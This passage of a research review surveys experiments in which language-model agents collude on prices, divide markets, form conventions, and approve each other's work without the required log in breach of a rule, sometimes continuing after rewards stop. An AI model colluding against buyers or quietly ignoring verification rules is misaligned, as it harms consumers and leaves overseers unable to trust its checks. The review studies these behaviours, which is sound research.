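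Every prompt made the user's long-run profit the top priority. One version, called the profit prompt here, also told the agent to explore different strategies but said that it "should not take actions which undermine profitability". Another, the volume prompt, told the agent to consider risky or aggressive options too, and to keep in mind that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither prompt asks for collusion, and a shopkeeper could easily have written either.

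Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times. Both produced prices above the one-round equilibrium of 1.47. With the volume prompt, the price averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, and the sellers' profit gain was about 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices were higher and profits came close to the cartel level. In some runs the sellers charged more than the cartel price.

The volume prompt states that a lower price usually sells more, and the profit prompt does not. Agents with the profit prompt also said this when asked, so the missing fact does not explain the difference. The wording seems to change which strategies the agents write down and then follow. Plans under the volume prompt were more often about undercutting and exploring, and less often about maintaining the price level and reacting to the competitor, than plans under the profit prompt.

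Prices stayed high when demand varied randomly and when the two products differed in quality. They also stayed high when one seller had the profit prompt and the other had the volume prompt. In that market, the seller with the volume prompt charged less and earned more than its rival. Fish and colleagues also asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion. It answered that it would not, so asking the model would not have warned anybody.

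### Price wars in the agents' plans

Fish and colleagues looked for the cause in the agents' plans. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60 percent of the 221 came from agents with the profit prompt. Because what a model writes may not drive its choices, they tested the link with a method they call implantation. They returned a finished run to an early round, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its insights, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average, compared with a cartel markup over cost of 0.925. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038 over another 4,032 trials.

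Both sets of trials deleted the insights, but prices moved in opposite directions, so the sentences must have had an effect beyond any effect of the deletion. The trials show that a plan to avoid price wars raises the price. It is harder to say whether such plans kept prices high in the original runs, because only one sentence in 400 expressed concern about price wars.

Fish and colleagues answer that agents with the profit prompt already behaved as though they had such a plan. Implanting one raised their prices by only 0.020, against 0.058 for agents with the volume prompt. A simpler possible explanation is that agents already charging higher prices had less room to raise them. The trials also covered only rounds 2 to 13, when the sellers were still settling on a price.

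The other piece of evidence is a regression, which estimates how closely each seller's price followed its rival's in the later rounds. With the profit prompt, a rival's cut of ten cents was associated with a cut of about one cent in the next round. With the volume prompt, the response was about a fifth of a cent. Fish and colleagues take this as a sign of reward and punishment, and the stronger response does go with higher prices. But a response of that size is too small to deter price cuts. By the demand formula, a seller that drops from a shared price of 1.80 to 1.70 for one round earns 0.028 more. If its rival responds with a one-cent cut that halves in every following round, the seller loses about 0.011 afterwards, so it still comes out ahead. The regression averages over ordinary price movements, and GPT-4 might respond much more strongly to a large, sudden cut. A deviation test of the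 kind used on Q-learners would show whether it does.

### The same prompts with later models

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a better model released two years after their first runs. It did not compete the price down, which averaged 1.79 in 21 runs with the profit prompt. Two sellers that both charge 1.79 have a profit gain of 0.89, slightly above that of the original Q-learners.

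*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used the same market and the same two prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1 and got weaker results. With the profit prompt, 76 percent of runs ended above the equilibrium price, but only about 5 percent ended above the cartel price. With the volume prompt, the average price was below the equilibrium, and only 29 percent of runs ended above it. The prompt's wording therefore affected prices in another company's model too, but the finding that both prompts lead to high prices did not replicate.

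Garra also noticed that the two sellers' prices stayed close together, and that when one seller's average was high, the other's usually was too. But prices in many runs were closer to the competitive price than to the cartel price, so sellers can follow each other closely and still compete.

Both teams chose a model only after checking that it could find the most profitable price when it had no competitor. Garra rejected DeepSeek-V3, the predecessor of the model finally used, because it failed this check. The results therefore apply to models that can price competently on their own.

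### Patience and information

Keppo and colleagues wrote the discount factor, the weight a seller gives to future profits, into the prompt to see whether impatient agents undercut each other. The sellers ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model trained to reason step by step before answering. The researchers repeated each condition ten times and stopped a run when the sellers' prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds.

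Two patient agents, with a discount factor of 0.95, settled on an average price of 1.80, 22 percent above the competitive price. Two impatient agents, with a discount factor of zero, settled at 1.47, almost exactly the competitive price. A patient agent paired with an impatient one ended at 1.62.

This is the best evidence so far that language-model agents collude in the economist's sense. The same model found the competitive price in the same market when told to ignore the future, so these agents, unlike many Q-learners, had not simply failed to discover that undercutting is profitable.

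Fish and colleagues also changed the volume prompt to state that profit received sooner is always preferable. Over 12 runs, the average price barely changed, at 1.685 against 1.689 before, but the agents' plans became 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, led the model to write more about it.

Another, less surprising explanation is that any discount factor above about 0.39 can support the cartel price in this market, so a seller that merely prefers early profit may have no reason to undercut. A seller with a discount factor of zero, which Keppo and colleagues used, does have a reason. The experiments also used different models, and nobody has yet tested GPT-4 with a numerical discount factor instead of the sentence.

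Keppo and colleagues then gave one patient agent its rival's past prices and hid them from the other. The price fell to 1.58, only 7 percent above the competitive level. Their theory predicts a fall because a seller that undercuts might now escape punishment. If the rival detects a cut with probability $\rho$, the condition for keeping to the cartel price becomes

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^D-\pi^M}{\pi^D-\pi^M+\rho\,(\pi^M-\pi^N)}$$

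If its rival is certain to detect a price cut, a seller should keep to the cartel price when its discount factor is at least 0.39, the threshold given earlier. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the threshold rises to 0.87. A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 should keep to the cartel price even if its rival notices only about one cut in thirty.

The agent without price data could surely have noticed more than that, since its own sales drop whenever its rival undercuts it. The price in the experiment therefore fell further than we would expect from this theory. Perhaps hiding the rival's prices simply kept the agent from matching them.

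### More than two sellers

Keppo and colleagues report that adding sellers eventually breaks up collusion. They found prices 36 percent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. But they used the competitive price for two sellers as the benchmark in every market. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, so these figures understate the markups. The demand formula gives the correct benchmark for each market.

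| Patient sellers | Average price reached | Competitive price for that number | Rise above it | Cartel price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 1.93 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 2.10 |

Against the corrected benchmarks, four sellers raise the price by as large a percentage as two. Three sellers reach the full cartel price of 2.00, although agents might pick that price just because it is a round number. Five sellers never settled within 1,000 rounds, so Keppo and colleagues recorded the lowest price in the final round, which makes the 15 percent too low, if anything. Adding sellers moves the price further from the cartel level and slows the agents down, but a market with five sellers is still not competitive.

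### Markets that mix different models

Competing firms are likely to buy their software from different companies. Lee filled a four-seller market with the cheapest model from each of four providers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. All received a shortened profit prompt and a table of the last 20 rounds, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Lee tested 11 combinations, running each 20 times for 200 rounds. The competitive price in this market is 1.33 and the cartel price is 2.05.

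| The four sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
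| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

As a share of cartel profit itself, the sellers in the all-Claude markets earned 88 percent and those in the all-Gemini markets 84 percent.

A low profit gain can result from overpricing as well as from competition. In 14 of the 20 all-GPT runs, prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20, so high that many buyers left the market. In four of the all-Gemini runs, every seller stayed at its opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Both buyers and sellers were worse off there than under a cartel, so it was not collusion in any useful sense.

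Opening prices explain much of the table. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the cartel price. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stopped falling after that. While prices were falling, Claude and Gemini sellers cut their own price about half the time when a rival newly undercut them. After round 30, they did so only about a fifth of the time.

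In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged six cents less and had a profit gain of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the Gemini sellers, which seldom responded to the lower prices. There is little sign that a threat of retaliation kept prices high. The agents seem to stop adjusting their prices while they are still high, more like Q-learners that stop exploring too early than like a cartel. However, many of the undercuts may have been only a few cents, and a much larger cut might have drawn a stronger response.

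The agents' notes do not fit the price-war explanation well either. DeepSeek sellers mentioned a price war in 53 percent of rounds and had low profits when they faced only each other. Claude sellers mentioned one in 4 percent of rounds and had the highest profits of any single-model market. When Fish and colleagues compared two prompts for one model, the prompt that led to more talk of price wars also led to higher prices, but this pattern does not hold across models. DeepSeek sellers may mention price wars because they are already in one.

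Mixing models made no clear difference overall. The profit gain averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Adding Gemini to a market tended to raise prices, apparently because Gemini starts and stops at the highest prices. Two GPT sellers were enough to prevent most markets from settling, because they kept moving their prices slightly toward their rivals' and the rivals reacted. Only the market with one seller using each model was significantly less collusive than the single-model markets, and half of its runs ended near the competitive price.

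Lee cautions that the result for any single pairing is weak. The runs came in two batches on consecutive days, and in the markets with Gemini and GPT, mixing models had a negative effect on the first day and a positive effect on the second.

Keppo and colleagues are more hopeful about diversity among sellers. When a language-model agent competed against a Q-learner, prices stayed between 2 and 8 percent above the competitive level, and the two never settled. But when they paired their 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version, the larger model set the price, the smaller one followed, and the price still reached 1.78. A competition authority that simply encouraged firms to use different software could get either Lee's nearly competitive market of four models or the market of Gemini and Claude, which was the most profitable for the sellers.

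### What the software asks of the model

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a more competitive market, in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every buyer. In one arrangement, modelled on Fish and colleagues', the agent sees the raw record of past prices, including its rival's, and sets one price every round. Two agents set up this way still kept prices high.

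In the other arrangement, the software consults the model only once every 25 or 50 rounds. It gives the model a summary of past market results, and the model returns a list of probabilities from which the software draws prices until the next consultation. Two such agents moved their prices toward the competitive price.

Bichler and colleagues think that the raw record makes it easy for agents to settle on a shared high price and keep to it. With summaries and probabilities, each failed attempt at a high price shifts probability toward lower prices. The two arrangements differ in several ways, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. The version with summaries and probabilities is also much cheaper to run, which gives sellers of low-value goods a reason to choose the version that is better for their customers.

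Bichler and colleagues put an agent that names single prices against one that returns probabilities and cannot see its rival's prices. The market did not settle. The first agent kept returning to a high price, and the second learned to stay just below it. Occasionally the first cut its price to win some sales, then raised it again. Both sellers could keep their prices above cost for long periods. Keppo and colleagues would not count this as collusion, because they require prices to converge.

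Firms have some reason to adopt language-model agents. These agents earned more than conventional learning programs did against the same kind of opponent, largely because they adapted quickly while the slower programs were still trying out prices. The advantage mostly disappeared against programs that calculate what every other price would have earned.

### Agents that can talk to each other

The experiments described so far did not let agents exchange messages. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost each tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One agent wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". Without a direct channel, the agents still matched each other's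 prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

The messages prove that the price floors are explicit collusion. The price matching is more ambiguous. Agents built on the same model often make the same choice in the same situation, as Anthropic found in other experiments, and these agents also had the same costs. Sellers of identical goods would also end up with identical prices if they competed as hard as they could. Distinguishing collusion from competition requires knowing how far the shared price was above cost.

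Fish and colleagues point to a similar case from 2026, in which the company Andon Labs had language models run simulated vending businesses. The models colluded using channels of communication other than prices. Fish and colleagues had deliberately closed off such channels in their own experiment, so they suspect that collusion could be more pronounced in real markets. Firms' agents may well exchange messages for ordinary reasons, such as placing orders.

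### Dividing the market

Firms can also avoid competition by dividing products between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two firms choose how much of two products to make, a setup known as Cournot competition. The price of each product was $100 - Q/2$, where $Q$ was the two firms' total output of that product. In the main version, the first firm made product A for 40 per unit and product B for 50, and the second firm had these costs the other way round. In each experiment, the same model ran both firms. They played 50 rounds without knowing how many there would be, and in each round they saw the history of the previous 15.

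If each firm maximises its profit in a single round, both firms make both products, each product sells for 63.33 and each firm earns 1,444. If each firm instead makes only the product it can make more cheaply and charges the monopoly price of 70, it earns 1,800. Consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they do pay, then falls by a third. In a run with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that Lin and colleagues present as typical, each firm ended up as the sole producer of one product, and consumer surplus fell to about 73 percent of the competitive level.

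Specialisation alone is weak evidence of collusion, because it saves resources when each firm makes what it can make most cheaply. It harms buyers when the firms then hold back output. Lin and colleagues found that many of the six models they tested divided the market, but only a few also restricted output at buyers' expense. Efficiency is a weaker explanation for the behaviour of GPT-4.1 agents, which still divided the market when the costs were 49 and 50 and specialising saved almost nothing.

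No firm went back into a product it had abandoned. Lin and colleagues infer that the agents expected retaliation. The payoffs are consistent with this. A firm that re-entered would gain 200 in the first round and then lose 356 in every later round if full competition returned, so any firm with a discount factor above 0.36 should stay out. But an agent that sees only the last 15 rounds soon has no record of what the abandoned product would earn, so it may stay out because it sees no reason in its data to go back. Forcing one firm to re-enter and observing the other's response would help distinguish these explanations.

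### Telling agents not to collude

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) repeated the market-division game with pairs of agents from the same provider and from different providers, running it 90 times in each condition. Half of the runs ended in severe collusion. Adding a written ban on collusion to the prompt did not reliably reduce it. When separate software monitored the market's public results and imposed penalties according to published rules, severe collusion fell to 5.6 percent of runs.

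Garra found something similar in the pricing game, where a warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Charging each seller the damages it could expect to pay for its high prices brought prices close to that level, and the difference between the profit prompt and the volume prompt was no longer significant. Keppo and colleagues, by contrast, report that GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, did respond when told to avoid collusion.

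These studies used different models, games and wordings, so they may not contradict each other. A ban could plausibly work better on prices than on market division, because an agent that stops making its more expensive product can describe this as specialisation, and then the ban does not seem to apply. A penalty works even if the agent does not recognise its behaviour as collusion, because the penalty reduces the profit the agent was told to maximise. Outside a simulation, though, the authority would first have to estimate the competitive price, which the experimenters can calculate.

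### How far these markets are from real ones

Language-model agents avoid the most serious practical objection to the Q-learning experiments because they need no training first and adjust their prices quickly. A shop that set its price once a day would complete Lee's 30 rounds of adjustment in a month. Fish and colleagues report that two airlines, Delta and Virgin Atlantic, and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu, have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools.

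The markets remain very simple. Costs never change, buyers follow a formula, and new sellers usually can't enter. Entry may matter a lot, because when Garra added a third seller that charged random prices, prices fell below the competitive benchmark with both prompts. This effect was larger than that of the warning or the damages. Prices that hold among two to five sellers for a few hundred rounds might not last if new sellers could enter at any time.

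The results also go out of date quickly. Lee used the cheapest models available in September 2026 and expects the ranking of the four to change as providers replace them. A firm that tested its pricing agent for collusion would have to repeat the test with every new version, and perhaps with every change to the prompt.

Real firms may also have a person review prices. Bichler and colleagues mention commercial designs in which an agent prepares price changes and an operator approves them. The operator would probably notice a price of 3.00 that had driven most customers away, but would have much less reason to object to a price of 1.79 that earns more than the competitive one.

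## What do AI agents coordinate on outside markets?

In experiments outside markets, groups of language-model agents have settled on a common word, divided up a search for software bugs, and violated their instructions by approving each other's work. They have also made identical choices without coordinating.

### A shared word

A convention is a behaviour that members of a group adopt because they expect the others to do the same, such as driving on the right. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language-model agents would form one, using the naming game, which researchers had already run with people and with simple simulated agents.

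The program repeatedly drew two agents at random from a group of 24. Each picked one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent could see both choices and the points from its last five encounters. The prompt described a game against one other player and did not mention the group. No agent earned anything for agreement across the group.

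The agents' choices rarely matched at first. Then a few letters became more common than the rest, and one of them became dominant. With three of the four models, all the agents were using the same letter by about round 15, where a round is a set of encounters across the whole group. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also settled on one letter in a similar number of rounds.

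An older version of the game uses no language models. One agent says a random word from its list. If the word is also on its partner's list, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the partner adds it. These fixed rules produce much the same rise in matches, so reaching agreement does not seem to take much intelligence. Each match makes the two agents more likely to use that word with their next partners, so a word that is slightly more common than the others becomes more common still.

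Over many runs, some letters won far more often than others, even though all the letters are equally good. When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups settled on A because single agents already preferred it. But groups also favoured one letter when single agents had no clear preference at the start. The clearest example was a choice between Q and M. The researchers also tested how many "committed" agents, which always play the other letter, it takes to overturn an agreement.

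| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M, of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 | 10 of 24 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Llama 3 agents opened with M slightly less than half the time, yet every group ended up using it. The Llama 3.1 agents show how this can happen. They nearly always kept their letter after a match and switched after one mismatch, whichever letter they had played. A preference for M appeared after two mismatches. Agents that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 percent of the time. Agents with the opposite history chose Q only 45 percent of the time, when they would have chosen it 85 percent of the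 time if they had treated the letters alike. By the third encounter, 56 percent of all choices were M. More of the later matches were then on M, which increased its lead.

Flint Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias among individually unbiased agents, but the agents are unbiased only when their memory is empty. A tester could find the asymmetry in a single agent by giving it those two histories. Predicting which letter wins would be harder, because that depends on how often each history comes up in play. The researchers point out that a forecast based on how Llama 3.1 agents behaved in the second round would have picked Q, which lost. The evidence for a bias is weaker for Claude than for the Llama models, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about one time in twelve.

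The share of committed agents needed to change a convention varied widely between models. In comparable experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 percent was enough. Claude groups switched at 21 percent, whichever letter they had settled on. A single committed agent among 48 could turn a Llama 3 group away from Q, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. Llama 2 groups gave up M only when a two-thirds majority was committed to Q. These thresholds are approximate because they come from ten runs each, and only three for Llama 3.

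Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suspect that the agents were reproducing what their training data contained about such games, including how they should end. They showed the game's prompt to 14 models and asked what it resembled, what a player should do after a match, and how the game would end. Most models identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice, and somewhat fewer predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code keeps only the last matched word on an agent's list, which makes repeating it trivial.

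In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that the models misjudge the game. Every model they asked answered that it was playing against one opponent. Sticking to the first successful letter works for two players, but it would prevent a group from agreeing, because different pairs start with different letters. Agents also could not learn from textbooks which letter should win, and textbook knowledge would not lead a group that already agrees to give up its letter under pressure from a minority.

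The reply is convincing about the choice of letter and the takeovers. But the models may well have learned from their training text to repeat what worked, so the experiment cannot show that agents without this knowledge would form conventions. The agents are coordinating in either case, since each one's choice depends on what its earlier partners did.

### Following the majority

The naming game rewards agents for choosing the same name. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) found that agents can coordinate without a reward or memory. The journal *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026, and Öz (2026) covered it that month for the news site ScienceAlert in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*.

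In one experiment, half of the agents in a group started with opinion "k" and half with opinion "z". At each step, a randomly chosen agent saw a list of all the other agents and their current opinions, then replied with the opinion it wanted to support. The prompt called the others "friends" but did not ask the agent to agree with them. In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while agents running on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. When groups reached agreement, they usually did so well before the agents had averaged ten choices each.

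One formula describes how nearly all of the ten models respond to the majority. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

Here $m$ is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. De Marzo and colleagues call $\beta$ the majority force. Suppose 30 agents hold the first opinion and 20 the second, so $m$ is 0.2. With $\beta = 0$, the agent ignores the others and chooses at random. It joins the majority 60 percent of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 77 percent of the time with $\beta = 3$. De Marzo told Öz that every model follows this law, although the 2025 version of the paper lists GPT-3.5 Turbo as an exception.

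Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of the rest. Below $\beta = 1$, no lasting majority forms. Above it, one opinion gains a lasting lead, but some agents may keep dissenting. Full agreement takes a stronger majority force, and the formula shows how much. In a group that already agrees, $m$ is 1, so an agent that chooses again will dissent with probability $1/(1+e^{2\beta})$, or roughly $e^{-2\beta}$. A group of $N$ agents therefore has about $N e^{-2\beta}$ dissenters at any time. This number falls below one when

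$$\beta > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$$

which is the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derive. With $\beta = 2$, a group of 50 has about one dissenter, who will often come round. A group of 1,000 has about 18, and all of them would have to come round at the same moment. Below the threshold, the time needed for full agreement grows exponentially with the size of the group. Above it, the time grows only with the logarithm.

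The threshold for agreement rises from about 2 for 50 agents to about 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, the majority force also falls as the group grows. The models were not noticeably worse at counting in long lists, so miscounting probably doesn't explain the decline. The largest group that can agree is the one at which the majority force drops to the threshold. De Marzo and colleagues put this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they examined.

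The researchers also started a group of 150 Llama 3 agents and split it by opinion whenever it failed to agree. They did the same with the resulting groups until each was small enough to reach agreement. One of these final groups had 25 agents. The splits followed a rule that the researchers had written into the simulation, so the agents did not choose to leave.

The headline figure of 1,000 agents rests on little data, because De Marzo and colleagues timed GPT-4 Turbo at that size in only one run. They compare the group sizes with Dunbar's number, a disputed estimate that people can maintain about 200 relationships, but these agents only read a list and had no relationships to maintain. The result may also not extend to meaningful choices. When the researchers named the options "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that the formula no longer fitted. De Marzo told Öz that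 the study shows a basic ingredient of coordination but does not show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

### Approving work without checking it

*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang, 2026) studies pairs of agents that come to approve each other's work in breach of a rule. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the game used in that study and analyses the transcripts that Shi, Zhang and Yang released.

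The two agents play ten episodes and remember all of them. In each episode, each agent completes its own task, such as checking code for bugs. The agents then exchange messages of at most 200 characters over five rounds, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only after it has received the complete log of the other's work. The log runs to thousands of characters and cannot fit into the messages, so the agents can obey the rule only by rejecting. But the pair earns 10 points each time an agent accepts correct work or rejects incorrect work.

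In Luo and colleagues' version, the partner's work is correct 87 percent of the time, so accepting it unseen earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earns 1.3. An agent that follows the rule and rejects unseen work learns after most episodes that its verdict was wrong. The pressure to break the rule grows as the agents get better at their tasks. Luo and colleagues calculate that if a correct verdict earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, the extra penalty for accepting faulty work would have to exceed 11 points before rejecting scored better. They also find that this penalty would have to grow without limit as the partner's work approached perfection.

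Across ten models, both agents accepted without the log at least once in 93.6 percent of the ten-episode sequences. According to *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, the practice became settled in 79 percent of sequences, and both agents accepted in 66 percent of all episodes.

The paper describes three ways in which pairs came to ignore the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents openly negotiated a deal in 90 percent of trials. GPT-5.6 Luna pairs most often did it by imitation (62.5 percent of cases), where one agent accepted, the pair earned the points, and the other lowered its standards too. In 68 percent of cases with Claude Opus 4.6, both agents decided to ignore the rule without discussing it. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), a later study of the same game, groups the routes into two, an explicit agreement or one agent privately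 relaxing the rule, so the distinction between imitation and silent parallel choice may not be sharp.

All three routes benefit the agents at the expense of their instructions, but one may not involve coordination. An agent's own verdict earns the same points whether its partner accepts or rejects. Two agents could therefore each learn from the feedback that accepting earns more points, and end up approving each other's work without either responding to the other's verdicts. Two petrol stations can similarly both raise their prices because the wholesale price has risen. Pairs that negotiate clearly coordinate, as do pairs in which one agent imitates the other.

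The points may also matter more as a hint about what the operator wants than for their own sake. Rzeczpospolita reports that when the researchers rewarded agents simply for accepting, whether or not the work was correct, collusion among Gemini 3.7 Flash agents fell from 72 percent to zero. A likely reason is that the original points rewarded accurate judgement, so the agents could tell themselves that they were serving the rule's purpose while breaking its wording, which they could not do when rewarded for accepting anything.

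The private notes that agents write after each episode fit this reading. In the released transcripts, Luo and colleagues found that 98 of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. When an agent that had been rejecting wrote such a note, it accepted in the next episode 64 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent after any other note. An agent that was about to accept anyway might write the same note, so the notes may not cause the change.

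Luo and colleagues then retrained a Qwen model with rewards that depended on whether the log had arrived. An agent always lost a point for accepting work without the log, even if the work was correct. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65 percent to 1 percent. During the test, the retrained agents still learned as often as before that their rejections had been wrong, but they wrote fewer than half as many notes relaxing the rule. They followed such a note 9 percent of the time, down from 72 percent. When the log could get through, they accepted as often as the original model did.

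Shi, Zhang and Yang's agents colluded without anyone suggesting it, which makes the behaviour emergent. In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in two other games a secret tool for colluding and described it as unfair to the other players. The agents used it when it gave them an advantage. This shows that these agents were willing to collude when invited to, but it is little evidence of whether agents would think of colluding themselves.

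### After the reward stops

If the reward leads agents to approve each other's work, removing it might stop them. Cahyono tested this with a shorter version of the game, in which the agents had two rounds of messages and only checked code. Each pair played until both agents had accepted in two episodes. Cahyono then saved the pair's history and resumed from it several times, changing one thing each time. Cahyono collected 15 such histories for each of three models. To replace an agent, Cahyono wiped its memory but kept its name. The table gives the share of subsequent episodes in which both agents accepted.

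| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One fresh agent, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One fresh agent, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
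| Two fresh agents, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two fresh agents, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start the practice but not to continue it. One DeepSeek agent wrote, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." The penalty deducted 10 points for each acceptance without the log, as much as a correct verdict earned, but it had no reliable effect until a message explained it. Even then, only the GPT agents changed their behavior much.

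With one fresh agent, joint approval was zero because the newcomer always rejected. The agent that kept its memory still accepted in 73 percent of its verdicts with GPT, 99 percent with DeepSeek and 56 percent with Gemini. When the reward continued, newcomers learned to accept as well. With GPT, pairs with one newcomer colluded two more times within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs for pairs of fresh agents. With Gemini, the figures were 13 and 4 of 15. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer ran on a different model.

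The Q-learners' high prices, by contrast, collapsed when researchers gave them new partners. The language-model agents have learned something more general, to treat a summary as good enough, and Cahyono notes that this does not depend on the partner. Much of what looks like a joint practice consists of two individual habits, although the partner still has some influence. GPT and Gemini agents accepted less often next to a newcomer that rejected than next to their old partner.

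The habits depend on memory, but not on the same part in every model. Deleting only the past messages between the agents ended collusion for GPT, reduced it to 45 percent for Gemini and left it at 100 percent for DeepSeek. Deleting only the private notes made little difference for any of the three. In a small pilot, GPT agents that could remember only their most recent episodes stopped colluding once they no longer remembered any rewarded ones.

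In another test, Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now get through and planted faults in one agent's work. The other agent read the log and accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases across the three models. An agent that accepted work purely out of habit would have missed the faults, so the agents seem to have adopted a looser reading of a rule they could not satisfy, then returned to the strict reading once they could follow it.

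Cahyono regards starting to collude as a reasonable adaptation, and continuing after the reward has ended as the real problem. His results may overstate how persistent collusion is, because he used only pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes, and slower pairs might stop more easily. He also tried a similar test in a pricing game, using the prompts of Fish and colleagues, but fresh agents in that game do not start out competing, so he could not tell lasting collusion from prices that had simply stayed where they were.

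### Dividing the work

Agents can also coordinate by taking on different work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and the task of finding security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent made the final decisions. Nobody assigned roles, but over the run the agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

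The group running on the Claude Mythos Preview model found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model writes), or about ten flaws per million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws in 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million. But roughly half of the flaws the group found were in code that the independent agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. The group's advantage may therefore come from its freedom to choose where to search, not from specialisation or the exchange of messages. The group also missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found.

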